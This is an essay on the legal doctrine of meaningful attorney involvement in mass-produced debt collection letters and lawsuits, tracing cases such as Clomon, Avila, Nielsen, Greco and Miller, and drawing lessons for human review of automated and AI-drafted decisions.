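# Meaningful human review of mass-produced legal documents, and what the court cases imply for AI oversight

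## What a lawyer's signature promises and how mass filing works

Debt collection lawsuits make up a large share of the civil cases in American state courts. A handful of national companies file most of them, using law firms that produce the papers in bulk. Software fills in a template from account data, and a lawyer signs the result. Since 1993, federal courts have held that a lawyer's signature on a collection document can mislead the recipient if the lawyer hardly looked at the case before signing. Under this doctrine, called meaningful attorney involvement, a document sent in a lawyer's name implies a degree of personal review and judgment by the lawyer. To apply it, judges have had to decide what counts as a real review of something a machine has prepared, including which records the reviewer has to open and whether a few seconds can ever be enough.

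### One debt, from the bank to the court

Daniel Bock defaulted on the balance of a MasterCard from HSBC Bank Nevada. A bank usually charges off a credit card account after about six months of missed payments, which means it records the balance as a loss. The borrower still owes the money, and the bank can sell the right to collect it. HSBC sold Bock's account to The Bureaus Investment Group, and the account then passed to Midland Funding, a large debt buyer. Debt buyers purchase defaulted accounts in bulk for a fraction of their face value and keep what they collect.

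Debt buyers often get little information about the debts they buy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal debt collection law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another consumer protection agency, described the trade when Bock's case reached an appeals court. According to their *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a seller may hand over only a spreadsheet with basic facts about each account. Buyers rarely receive account-level documentation (the original records of a debt, such as statements, the card agreement and proof of each sale). Sellers generally disclaim the accuracy of the data, and the contract often limits the buyer's access to the underlying records. Aneja, Byeon and colleagues explain in *More Paper in California* (2024) that errors can build up in the spreadsheet with each resale.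 A buyer may then sue the wrong person, or sue over a debt the borrower has already paid.

Midland sent its data on Bock to Pressler & Pressler, a collection law firm in New Jersey. The file held his name, address and Social Security number, the balance, the interest rate, and several dates, including those of his recent payments. Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, traced what the firm did with the file. The two sides disputed almost none of the facts.

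Employees who were not lawyers first checked that the file was complete. An outside vendor then ran a scrub, an automated check for reasons not to proceed. It checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt, whether he lacked a verifiable address, and whether the firm already had a claim against him. A second scrub, on the firm's own computers, repeated much of this and also looked for a lawyer representing him or a note that he no longer owed anything. Neither scrub found a reason to stop, so the software put the data into a form letter on the firm's letterhead, demanding $8,021.57. The letter included a disclaimer that no lawyer at the firm had yet personally reviewed his account.

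Bock did not reply. After 35 days, other non-lawyers went over the same data, this time also checking the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Another team confirmed the address and county and used a template to generate a one-page complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The complaint referred to "the defendant(s) HSBC BANK NEVADA", though the bank was not a defendant, and nothing in it showed that the debt came from a MasterCard.

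The complaint then joined an electronic queue for the one lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey suits. He saw the draft on one monitor and a summary of the client's data, with any warning flags, on the other. If the two matched and no flag appeared, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. The firm sued Bock less than six weeks after opening his file.

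These checks have some value because they keep a firm from suing people who are dead or under bankruptcy protection, and software applies them consistently to every file. But they mostly look for gaps and warning signs in the data, or compare one copy of the data with another. As the CFPB and FTC pointed out, nothing in the record showed a step for checking whether the amount in the spreadsheet was correct. A wrong balance could have gone through if the file was complete and belonged to a living person with a good address.

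Bock answered the complaint himself, writing that he was not aware of the bill and asking for evidence of it. He later hired a lawyer and settled for $3,000. Most people in his position don't answer the complaint, hire a lawyer or settle.

### Who else might catch a mistake

A defendant who does not respond usually loses by default judgment, an order to pay that a court issues without weighing the merits of the claim. The creditor can then have part of the defendant's wages withheld (garnishment) or take money from a bank account.

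Nobody keeps a national count of debt suits, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that up to 4.7 million were filed in 2022. Filings have grown since. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a further rise in 2025, when St. Louis County, Missouri, had nearly twice its 2019 total. Fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer. In Massachusetts, cases rose by 60% in two years, according to GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026). One Georgia firm alone filed more than 350,000 suits in five years, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014).

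The usual figure for default judgments, more than 70%, is limited to places that had data and covers roughly the decade before its source, Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). Aneja and colleagues examined over 1.6 million cases filed in 16 California counties between 2011 and 2020. They found that 49% of all cases filed ended in default judgment and only 8% of defendants responded. The *Debt Collection Lawsuit Tracker*, from Princeton University's Debt Collection Lab, has newer counts covering July 2022 to March 2025. In those counts, the share of suits ending in default judgment was about 80% in North Dakota, 22% in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and 2% in Riverside County, California.

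Part of that spread is probably an artifact of the data. The Debt Collection Lab's *Get the data* page warns that courts record default judgments in different ways, which can produce undercounts. Some of the newest suits must also still have been open when the count stopped. Even a single court's rate can be uncertain. The Lab's *Connecticut* page gives a default rate of 71% for small claims, but the rate calculated from the suits and default judgments it lists is 61%. The response rate may be more useful here, and California's response rate means that about 92 in 100 defendants never contested anything.

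A judge or clerk could in principle stop a bad claim that nobody contests, but there is little evidence that they do. *More Paper in Connecticut* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 debt-buyer suits drawn at random from small claims filings of 2021 and 2022. State rules required the plaintiffs to attach proof of the debt and of their ownership of it. None of the 88 filings fully complied, all but one lacked the contract, and most still ended in a default judgment. The sample is small, but the researchers estimate from it that the true rate of full compliance is below 5%. The missing papers don't make the debts false, but they do mean that the court gave judgment without the proof its own rules required.

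Some courts and legislatures are trying to change this. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require courts to confirm that the documents are accurate and authentic. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on AI support for the people who review debt claims. Pew Charitable Trusts cite preliminary results in which review with this support produced 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than review without it. But in a large share of cases, the defendant still does not respond and the court does not look closely, so the lawyer who signs may be the last person able to stop a wrong claim.

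### The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act

Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) in 1977. Its most relevant provision here is section 1692e, *False or misleading representations*, which forbids a debt collector to use "any false, deceptive, or misleading representation or means" in collecting a debt and lists examples. Subsection (3) covers the false representation "or implication" that a communication is from an attorney, so a document can violate it without containing a false sentence. Subsection (10) is a catch-all for false representations and deceptive means of collecting. Courts sometimes also apply subsection (9), which covers writings that create a false impression of their source, authorization or approval. The current federal regulation, the CFPB's *False, deceptive, or misleading representations or means*, repeats the ban.

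Courts judge what a document implies from the viewpoint of the least sophisticated consumer, a trusting and inexperienced reader, so that the law protects "the gullible as well as the shrewd". This reader still has a basic level of understanding and is willing to read with care, which rules out bizarre interpretations. The test is objective, so plaintiffs do not have to prove that the document misled them personally.

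For its first nine years the Act exempted lawyers who collected debts for clients. Congress had expected bar associations to police these lawyers, and it repealed the exemption in 1986 after that failed. People still disputed whether the Act covered lawsuits as well as letters and phone calls until the Supreme Court decided *Heintz v. Jenkins* (Breyer, 1995), a case about a car loan. George Heintz, a bank's lawyer, had written that the borrower, Darlene Jenkins, owed $4,173 for insurance, and Jenkins sued him, arguing that the loan agreement did not allow the charge. The Court held unanimously that the Act applies to lawyers' litigation, because a lawyer who regularly sues over unpaid consumer debts is, in ordinary English, attempting to collect them, and because Congress had removed the whole exemption without adding a narrower one for litigation. The Court did not decide how closely a lawyer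 must examine a case before signing, but collection firms could no longer argue that their lawsuits lay outside the Act.

The money at stake in any one case is modest. Under section 1692k of the U.S. Code, an individual has one year to sue and can recover actual damages, up to $1,000 in additional damages, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. In a class action, each named plaintiff can also receive up to $1,000 in additional damages. The other members together can receive no more than $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth in additional damages, whichever is less. For a firm worth $10 million, that cap would be $100,000, or $10 each for 10,000 members. A collector is not liable if it shows that the violation was an unintentional, bona fide error and that it maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it.

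### Rule 11 and the implied claim of review

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. States have equivalent rules. Under New Jersey's, which governed the complaint against Bock, the signature also certifies that the lawyer has read the document. These rules have a practical weakness as a check on mass filing, because the opposing party usually has to ask for sanctions, and someone who never responds to a lawsuit won't do that. In New Jersey, the party seeking sanctions must also first notify the signer and allow time to withdraw the paper.

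McNulty explained that not every breach of a court rule violates the FDCPA, but the rules help define what a lawyer's signature on a complaint implies. A person who receives a signed complaint can reasonably conclude that a lawyer knows something about the case and has used professional judgment in bringing it.

Bock really had run up the charges on his card. Pressler & Pressler objected that its complaint contained no false allegations, and McNulty called the objection a red herring. The later cases depend on this point. The wrong is falsely implying that a lawyer reviewed the matter, which can be wrong even if the debt is real and the amount is correct.

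The firm also argued on appeal that real attorneys had filed a real suit, so nobody was deceived. The CFPB and FTC replied that a consumer who believes a lawyer has assessed the claim is more likely to pay and less likely to raise a defense or ask whether an unfamiliar debt buyer owns the debt. The agencies were reasoning about how people read legal papers, and the legal test does not require them to measure the effect. There is some evidence that responding to a suit matters. In a 2011 study by Mary Spector, which the agencies cited, more than 60% of suits were dismissed when the defendant appeared. Some of those debts were surely valid, since a firm may drop a contested case because it costs too much to pursue.

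Language models may be making mass filing even cheaper. The National Center for State Courts suggested in 2025 that AI was partly behind a rise in contract cases, a category that includes debt suits and grew by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, as Pew Charitable Trusts reported. The timing fits only partly, because ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts of debt complaints. She considers it an open question whether lawyers vet those drafts before filing.

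The same question arises whenever a person approves an AI system's decision, whether to file a lawsuit or refuse an insurance claim. If an organization lets people believe that a person reviewed their case, what must that person have looked at and judged for the belief to be true?

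## Clomon, Avila and Nielsen, where lawyers lent their names to collection letters

Courts first addressed that question in three cases about collection letters sent in bulk under a lawyer's name. Two federal appeals courts decided the cases between 1993 and 2002. In all three, the courts held the lawyers liable without a trial on that question, because nobody disputed how the lawyers had worked.

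### Signatures on letters the lawyer never saw

Christ Clomon allegedly owed $9.42 to American Family Publishers, which sold magazine subscriptions. The publisher used a collection agency, NCB, that wrote to about a million of the publisher's debtors a year. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, described the system in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993). NCB's computer took names and balances from the publisher's tapes, put them into form letters, and mailed more letters on a fixed schedule to anyone who did not reply. Clomon's first letter came from an "account supervisor". The next five were on the letterhead of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel, with a facsimile of his signature.

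Jackson was in fact a lawyer and did hold that job, which paid about $24,000 a year. He had approved the wording of the letters and the procedure for sending them. But he had never looked at Clomon's file or at any letter addressed to her, even though one of those letters said he had advised NCB that it could lawfully collect her debt. The court found that he had violated the FDCPA. Clomon had no actual damages, but Jackson had to pay her $1,000 in additional damages, the maximum allowed.

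Three years later the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered a similar operation in *Avila v. Rubin* (1996). Albert Rubin, a lawyer, had founded a collection agency, Van Ru, and owned 80% of it. He also ran a law office in the same building, with one other lawyer and about 35 "legal assistant collectors". When Van Ru failed to collect a debt, it passed the account to the law office. A collector there used a training manual Rubin had developed to decide whether to send a letter, and told the computer to print it with Rubin's signature. Raul Avila, who had a student loan, received two letters from Van Ru and then three from Rubin.

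Rubin's office sent about 270,000 letters a year, or 133 per working hour. If he had done nothing else, he would have had 27 seconds for each. But he reviewed none of them, and his staff came to him only when something unusual happened.

Judge Terence Evans, who wrote the opinion, noted from *Clomon* that Jackson had not reviewed the debtors' files, decided when to send a letter, approved letters on someone else's recommendation or seen them before they went out. Jackson also did not know who was getting them. The same was true of Rubin. Evans held that a lawyer's letter implies that the lawyer had some personal part in the decision to send it, and had made "a considered, professional judgment" that the person is behind on the debt and is a candidate for legal action. A lawyer's letter is more useful to a collector than one from an agency because, as Evans wrote, a consumer who gets one knows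 the stakes have risen.

Rubin and Van Ru argued that the collection industry needed mass mailing because it was efficient. The *Clomon* court had already rejected this argument because a deceptive technique is unlawful however well it works. They also argued that a ruling against Rubin would condemn the use of paralegals in any law office. Quoting the trial judge, Evans answered that lawyers normally consider the case and approve a paralegal's work before it goes out. A lawyer could therefore still act on an assistant's recommendation, as long as the approval was real.

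The court also rejected the defendants' demand for survey evidence of how recipients had understood the letters, so the case produced no measure of how many people were misled. Rubin had to pay $84,983. Van Ru paid $20,000 for a different violation, which Rubin had also committed. The first letter obscured the notice that debtors have 30 days to dispute a debt.

### What Dickerson checked

Jackson and Rubin had almost nothing to do with individual accounts, so their cases could not show how much checking would have been enough. David Dickerson, the lawyer in the Seventh Circuit's *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), looked at a line of data about every account. He had practiced law in Virginia for more than 30 years, attended seminars on the FDCPA and trained his staff to comply with it. In 1997 he agreed to write to people who were behind on their GM credit card payments. His client Household,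 an affiliate of the bank that issued the cards, sent him about 2,000 accounts a month.

Household delivered the accounts on a computer disk that listed the account number, name, address, balance and amount past due for each. Dickerson's staff loaded the data and checked it on screen for obvious gaps and errors. A mailing company then printed the list and sent it back, and someone at the firm stamped the printout with a checklist, which Dickerson and his staff initialed as they completed three levels of review.

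Reviewers removed duplicates and flagged incomplete or wrong entries. They compared the names with the firm's database of bankruptcy notices. They also removed anyone in Colorado, Connecticut or West Virginia, where Dickerson did not send letters. The computer searched for those states, and staff also read through the list for any it had missed. A lawyer always did the final level of review. Dickerson personally reviewed nearly all the printouts, spending about two minutes on each page of forty accounts, or three seconds per account.

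The firm next told Household which debtors would and would not get a letter, and waited at least 24 hours for corrections. Then the mailing company ran one more computer check, printed the letters on Dickerson's letterhead with a facsimile of his signature, and mailed them. If a debtor wrote back to Dickerson, his staff picked one of six form letters to match the type of reply. He signed it and forwarded everything to Household, which dealt with the debtor.

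### Why the checks were not enough

Judge Ilana Rovner acknowledged that Dickerson had done more than Jackson or Rubin. He had read the standard cardholder agreement and knew who was receiving his letters. She still concluded that he had not made a professional judgment about anyone's debt and could not have made one with the information he had. Household gave him no debtor files and no access to its account system, and he never asked for more. In his standard letter to Household, he wrote that he assumed the claims were accurate and that Household had told him of any disputes. If that was all he had to go on, spending three minutes instead of three seconds on each line of the printout would have made little difference.

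The checks also called for no judgment. Whether a person has declared bankruptcy or lives in Colorado is a yes-or-no question, and Household had already screened for both before it sent the disk. Rovner treated the three seconds spent on each account as confirmation of how cursory the review was. At that rate, a month's 2,000 accounts would take only 100 minutes, yet Dickerson had testified that he spent two to three hours a day on Household's work. Most of that time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to the replies and phone calls, so his total hours are weak evidence of how closely he looked at any one account.

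Rovner also relied on the business arrangement. Household paid $2.45 per account whatever the letter achieved, and 99 cents of that went to the mailing company. She inferred that Household was buying the "marquee value" of Dickerson's name. He had no authority to settle a debt or agree to a payment plan, and Household never asked him to sue anyone, although he regularly sued for other clients. He had written the form letter before Household hired him. These facts help show what Household wanted from Dickerson, but they are weaker evidence about whether he reviewed the accounts, because a well-paid lawyer who often went to court could still sign letters without opening a file. Rovner also wrote that using a form letter does not rule out a lawyer's genuine involvement.

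### The company behind the letters

The FDCPA usually does not apply to creditors that collect their own debts, but it does apply to a creditor that collects under another name and so suggests that a third party is involved. Rovner held that Household had done this. Household had chosen the debtors, supplied the facts and made the final decision on who was on the mailing list. It also handled the replies and decided whether to take further action. The letters were therefore really Household's, and it shared Dickerson's liability.

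Household pleaded the defense for unintentional, bona fide errors. It argued that it had hired a reputable lawyer and that his three-part review appeared to comply with the law. Courts disagreed at the time about whether the defense covered mistakes about the law. Rovner assumed that it did, but still rejected Household's defense. *Avila* had been decided almost a year before Household hired Dickerson, and Rovner thought no reasonable creditor or lawyer could have read it and believed this arrangement was lawful.

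The Second Circuit later reached a similar result in a split decision on mortgage default notices, according to a note by the law firm Goodwin Procter. The borrowers alleged that the creditor had written the substance of the notices itself and sent them on the letterhead of a law firm, which marketed this use of its letterhead as a "collection tool". The court ruled that the creditor could be liable. Hiring an outside reviewer does not protect a company that still makes all the decisions itself.

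After losing in the trial court, the defendants in *Nielsen* had agreed to pay $250,000 if their appeal failed. Ann Nielsen, the cardholder who brought the case, received $1,500, and the class's lawyers received $85,000. The remaining $163,500 comes to about $47 for each of the roughly 3,500 people notified of the suit. Like Bock, Nielsen really was behind on her card, by more than 120 days.

### The test in 2002

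Across the three cases, the courts considered whether the lawyer had reviewed the individual debtor's file, formed a professional judgment about the debt and decided to send the letter. Jackson, Rubin and Dickerson did none of these things, so their cases don't settle what happens to a lawyer who, for example, reads the file quickly, or reads it carefully but leaves the decision to the client. The need to review the file seems the most firmly established, because Rovner called professional involvement with it *Avila*'s "central requirement". But neither court specified which records make up a file or set a minimum time for reading it.

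Later courts extended the rule to lawsuits, including the one against Daniel Bock. Courts also rejected some challenges to letters, including one reported by the law firm Orrick (2023) in which the lawyer's review was partly automated.

### Telling people that nobody has looked

A firm that does not want to review every account can instead admit that it hasn't. The court in *Clomon* allowed for this, writing that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the case, "at least in the absence of language to the contrary".

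The law firm Trauner, Cohen & Thomas used such language in a 2002 letter to Andrew Greco about a Bank of America debt. The body of the letter said, in normal type, that at this time no attorney with the firm had "personally reviewed the particular circumstances of your account". Judge Guido Calabresi held in the Second Circuit's *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas, L.L.P.* (2005) that this was enough. He reasoned that lawyers may work as ordinary debt collectors if even the least sophisticated consumer can tell that they are not acting as lawyers at the time. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later followed *Greco* and accepted another conspicuous disclaimer, according to insideARM, a collection-industry trade publication.

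The Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay printed almost the same sentence on the back of its letter, with a boxed notice on the front referring readers to the reverse side for important information. Two appeals courts considered what appears to be the same form letter. In a 2009 case over a debt of $448.97, the Fifth Circuit held that the letter might deceive an unsophisticated reader and sent the case back for more evidence. The court said that some letters are lawful because they carry a clear and well-placed disclaimer, some are plainly deceptive, and others, like Kay's, fall in between because their messages are contradictory.

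The Third Circuit went further in *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay, PC* (2011). Darwin Lesher received two letters from Kay's firm about a home equity loan. The court held that both violated the Act and upheld an award of $1,000. Judge Cowen wrote that the disclaimer did little to explain the firm's role, because it contradicted the message on the front that the creditor had hired a law firm to collect the debt. He also noted that Kay's disclaimer was on the back, unlike Greco's. The court left open whether a better disclaimer could ever be enough for a letter on a lawyer's letterhead.

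The contradiction can't explain why Greco lost and Lesher won, because Greco's letter was also on a law firm's letterhead and went further than Kay's by stating that the firm "represents" the bank. The main remaining difference is the disclaimer's position on the page. Judge Jordan, who dissented in *Lesher*, did not think the position should matter. He argued that the disclaimer contained no legal jargon and that a reader told to turn the page would turn it. Cowen and Jordan were both describing an imaginary reader, and neither cited evidence of how many real readers look at the back of a collection letter.

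Kay asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the summary on SCOTUSblog's *Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay, P.C. v. Lesher* page, the firm stressed in its petition that the disclosure was true and that the same letter would have been lawful from any collector that was not a law firm. In January 2012, the Court declined to hear the case.

### When the letterhead itself is a promise

Four months later, two committees appointed by New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled out disclaimers for lawyers in that state. The court had recently disciplined a lawyer who let a collection agency use his name and letterhead for a monthly fee, and it had asked the committees whether their old rules still suited modern collection firms. The New Jersey Committee on the Unauthorized Practice of Law and Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics' *Debt Collection Practices* (2012) reaffirmed that a lawyer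 must individually review the file, make appropriate inquiry and exercise professional judgment before a letter goes out on a law firm's letterhead. A lawyer who skips this is grossly negligent, and one who lets staff or a client send the letters anyway also engages in deceit.

The committees accepted that the FDCPA "arguably permits" law firms to send letters as ordinary debt collectors, but state ethics rules don't. A New Jersey lawyer may own a collection business only if it is entirely separate from the law practice, in different premises and with no joint advertising. A law firm therefore can't send a letter as an ordinary debt collector, whatever disclaimer it prints.

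This was an old position. In *Opinion 506* (1982), the New Jersey Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics declined to define how far a lawyer may go in lending a name to a client's collection work and told lawyers not to do it at all. In 1976, the American Bar Association had decided that a lawyer who planned to send form letters could not rely only on a client's written assurance that the debts were "justly due". Some twenty years later, Dickerson relied on much the same assumption. New York has a narrower rule. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 813* (2007), a lawyer who collects debts as a non-legal service may not use law firm letterhead for it. A letter that is acceptable under *Greco* may therefore still violate professional ethics rules.

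*Greco* seems right on the narrow question of deception. A person who has read a plain statement that no lawyer has looked at the account has not been misled about that. But the balance may still be wrong despite the disclaimer, and the recipient, who often won't respond even to a lawsuit, is left to notice the mistake.

There is also some reason to doubt that disclaimers fully work. If they canceled the whole effect of the letterhead, a creditor would gain nothing by using a law firm's letterhead instead of a collection agency's. This argument is stronger against a firm that never sues than against one that, like Pressler & Pressler, writes as a first step toward court. In September 2011, only three days after opening Bock's file, the firm sent him a letter with a disclaimer nearly identical to the one in *Greco*. McNulty quoted the letter in *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*.

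The disclaimer applied only at the time the letter was written. When the firm sued Bock a few weeks later, a lawyer had to sign the complaint, and no disclaimer removes the duty of inquiry that comes with signing.

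## The Miller litigation and the records a reviewer must read

David Dickerson lost partly because his client never gave him the debtors' files, but the court did not say which records would have been enough. Judges in New York came closer to answering that question in a lawsuit that lasted more than eight years. The plaintiff, Arthur Miller, was a lawyer who had bought clothes with a Lord & Taylor department store card and then refused to pay the $1,618.14 balance.

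### How the file shrank on its way to New York

In February 2000 Miller wrote to the store to dispute its charges, interest and fees, and offered $750 to settle. The store sent his account to Wolpoff & Abramson, a Maryland law firm it had used for about 30 years. According to the Second Circuit's *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson, L.L.P.* (2003), Ronald Abramson, a partner, had Miller's contact details and balance, several account dates, and a summary of the store's recent customer service notes. After looking at these he "activated a print command", and the firm's computer produced a form letter.

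Two more letters followed, the last offering to accept 80% of the balance, but Miller still did not pay. Wolpoff's lawyers could not practice in New York, so they referred the case to a firm there, Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz, through a service called the National Attorney Network. Judge Mauskopf (2009), in *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz*, reconstructed what information the New York firm received. The network's software had preset fields that did not fit most of what Wolpoff knew. The firm received Miller's name, Social Security number, address, telephone number, account number and balance, and a note that he was a lawyer. It did not learn that he had disputed the debt or that either side had offered to settle. The store's own file held the card agreement, his letters and his full payment history, but the firm could get these only by asking Wolpoff, and nobody there asked.

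Six days after the referral, Mitchell Slamowitz signed a letter to Miller by hand. He and his law partner, David Cohen, signed 211 collection letters that day. In August a paralegal noted in the firm's computer system that she had reviewed the file and approved a summons and complaint for printing. Slamowitz signed those too, and the firm sued Miller for the balance plus $323.63 in lawyers' fees. Miller eventually settled for $1,200, but by then he had sued both law firms and the network.

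### The appeals court declines to write a list

The first trial judge ruled for the firms before Miller could question anyone under oath, relying on written statements in which Abramson and Slamowitz described their reviews. In 2003 the Second Circuit decided that the ruling was premature and sent the question of attorney involvement back for evidence. The court said the seven items Slamowitz had seen did not establish that he had used any professional judgment, and wrote that "merely being told by a client that a debt is overdue is not ..."

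The court would not yet approve Abramson's review either, although his file was fuller. Emanuel (2003), in *Second Circuit Orders Discovery on Debt Collection Practices*, reported Miller's allegation that Wolpoff took in more than 55,000 new accounts a month. A jury could find that the letters were not really from a lawyer if evidence showed that the firms had rushed through thin files and then issued letters at the push of a button. The letters were lawful if the firms had reviewed enough information for a lawyer to make a real decision.

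Miller asked the court to require every lawyer to read, at minimum, the card contract, the debtor's credit report, and either an account statement or a complete record of payments. The court refused because a lawyer might already know a client's contracts and practices well enough to do without some of these documents. It gave the example of a lawyer who arranges for the client's summary to include the entire payment history. The firms sought a further appeal, which the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Wolpoff & Abramson, L. L. P. v. Miller* (2003).

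Wolpoff then settled with Miller through a consent judgment, which included a statement that Miller had found no violation in how the firm handled his account. The New York firm continued to contest the case.

### Relying on someone else's review

The New York firm argued that it could build on Wolpoff's review of the account because Miller had accepted that the review was lawful. Many organizations with several layers of checking would recognize this argument. In *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson, L.L.P.*, Judge Dearie (2007) agreed that lawyers may rely to some degree on others, including clients, paralegals and other lawyers. But they must have a good reason to trust the other person's work when they sign, and they must make the final judgment themselves.

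When asked whether he had looked at signed card receipts, Slamowitz answered, "I rely on my client." He said he had personally done nothing to review the store's procedures for forwarding accounts. He looked at a debtor's name, address and Social Security number to check that they appeared "legitimate on its face". His partner Cohen was responsible for knowing the store's billing practices and reading its card agreement. Dearie called this "double reliance", because Slamowitz relied on the client for his opinion of the debt and on Cohen for his opinion of the client. The firm said it had a copy of the agreement on file, but that did not help if the person signing had not read it.

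After the trial, Mauskopf reached the same conclusion about Wolpoff. Slamowitz had visited the firm's offices and been "impressed", but he could not recall its procedures in any detail. She also explained that the law requires a second review, even if it may only duplicate the first, because two lawyers can read the same papers and disagree about whether they justify a lawsuit.

Another problem with relying on Wolpoff's review was that it came before the decision to sue. Abramson testified that in February he had judged it appropriate "to merely send a validation letter", a first notice that tells people they can dispute the debt. Wolpoff decided to sue months later, because Miller had not responded to its letters and calls. Even a careful review in February would not have settled whether to sue, which was the question Slamowitz faced in August.

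### What Slamowitz should have read

Mauskopf held that a lawful review in this case required at least the card agreement and the store's own file on its attempts to collect. Slamowitz had not requested or received either one.

The agreement mattered because Ohio law governed it and did not allow the claim for lawyers' fees. Slamowitz admitted that he had known neither fact. The mistake added 20% to what his firm demanded in court. In her view, a lawyer who doesn't know which state's law governs his own lawsuit has not met even the general duties of a lawyer, let alone the FDCPA's stricter ones.

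A clerk with a checklist could easily have missed this mistake. The agreement did provide for lawyers' fees, as Emanuel noted, so a simple comparison with the contract would not have revealed a problem. To catch it, a reviewer had to read the contract, see which state's law applied and know what that law said about such clauses. Miller raised the Ohio point too late to base a claim on it, so the judge used it only as evidence of how little Slamowitz had looked into the case.

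Failing to get the store's file was a separate violation. Mauskopf's model of proper effort was Abramson, a witness the New York firm had called. He described learning from the customer service notes that Miller disputed the balance, had made an offer that the store rejected, and had told the store to stop contacting him. She did not believe that Slamowitz could have reached an independent judgment without material that Abramson considered critical.

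Abramson's review may have been less careful than his testimony suggests. Wolpoff had settled, so Miller no longer had much reason to attack Wolpoff's review at trial. Abramson had also approved Miller's file on the same day that it arrived and went through automated screening. Abramson's testimony is good evidence of which records are useful, but weaker evidence of how carefully he read them.

Cohen argued that his work setting up the firm's screening procedures amounted to an extra level of attorney review for every account. Mauskopf rejected this because the question was whether a lawyer had considered Miller's case in particular. She cited a 1997 decision that found it insufficient for a lawyer to have designed the criteria for a computerized review and looked over the mailing list before the letters went out. The paralegal's approval of the complaint could not substitute for a lawyer's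 review either, since Slamowitz had played no part in it.

All this came from one trial judge, whose ruling does not bind other courts. She said that the answer depends on the facts of each case. The judge in Bock's case later used a more general test, while some settlements with regulators listed specific documents.

### Time and proof

Two lawyers who did nothing else for eight hours would have had about four and a half minutes for each of the 211 letters, far more than Rubin's 27 seconds or Dickerson's three seconds. Dearie pointed out that the partners might not have reviewed all 211 on the day they signed them, and said that volume alone could not prove a violation. The firm sent 3,284 first letters that month with nine lawyers and eighteen paralegals. Mauskopf treated the volume as supporting evidence, and her main findings would stand without it.

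Mauskopf gave more weight to the firm's electronic records. Staff who were not lawyers had logged what they did to Miller's file and when, but Slamowitz's initials first appeared on November 30, 2000, the day Miller answered the lawsuit. Two years before Mauskopf's ruling, Dearie had found these records inconclusive because the firm said that lawyers could open a file without creating an entry. At trial the partners blamed the missing entries on Slamowitz's absent-mindedness and the lack of an industry standard for record keeping, and Mauskopf did not believe them. Slamowitz claimed to remember Miller's file, but only because Miller shared a name with well-known people. Wolpoff, by contrast, had a dated entry that only Abramson had the computer access to make.

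Some collection lawyers dislike this kind of inquiry. An article in insideARM complained that the cases let judges and juries second-guess lawyers and invade attorney-client privilege. A log of which records a lawyer opened would address part of that complaint, because it need not reveal any advice.

### Why more time with the summary would not help

A lawyer who had only the seven items that reached Slamowitz and the usual screening databases could catch some mistakes but would need other records to catch others. The table gives examples of both.

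| Possible mistake | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| The Social Security number has a digit missing | Summary |
| The debtor lives in a state where the firm cannot sue | Summary |
| The firm already has the same account | Summary, matched against the firm's other files |
| The debtor is dead or bankrupt | Summary, matched against outside databases |
| The store failed to credit a payment | Payment history, or the debtor's letters and receipts |
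| The debtor disputes the charges | Letters and customer service notes |
| The law forbids the interest or fees | Card agreement, read with the law that governs it |
| The deadline for suing has passed | Payment history and the governing law |
| The company suing does not own the debt | Assignment, the document that transfers a debt to its buyer |

The assignment was not an issue for Miller, because the store had hired lawyers to collect the debt instead of selling it. Bock's account had passed through two buyers, so checking the assignment would have been essential.

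If the store had received a $200 payment from Miller and left it out of his balance, he would have owed $1,418.14, but the summary would still have shown $1,618.14. A lawyer could study the summary for an hour and have no reason to doubt that figure, because it is a believable sum for a store card and the summary contains nothing to compare it with. With the payment history, the same lawyer could add up the entries and find the mistake in a few minutes.

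The payment history can be wrong too, because it comes from the store's computers. Abramson trusted his data because the store used the same data to produce its bills. If the store had never recorded the $200, the history would contain the same mistake as the balance. Only Miller's letters or his bank records could then reveal it, which is a good reason to read a debtor's complaints as well as the creditor's figures.

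In the real case, Slamowitz's letter demanded about $58 more than his firm sued for five weeks later. The judges did not explain the difference, but it may have been interest, which Wolpoff had chosen not to pursue. Someone with only the seven items could not have worked out which amount was right.

### The objection from cost

Fetching original records for every account costs money, and most people who get these letters probably do owe something, as Miller did. If the debts are mostly valid, most of the extra reading will not change the outcome.

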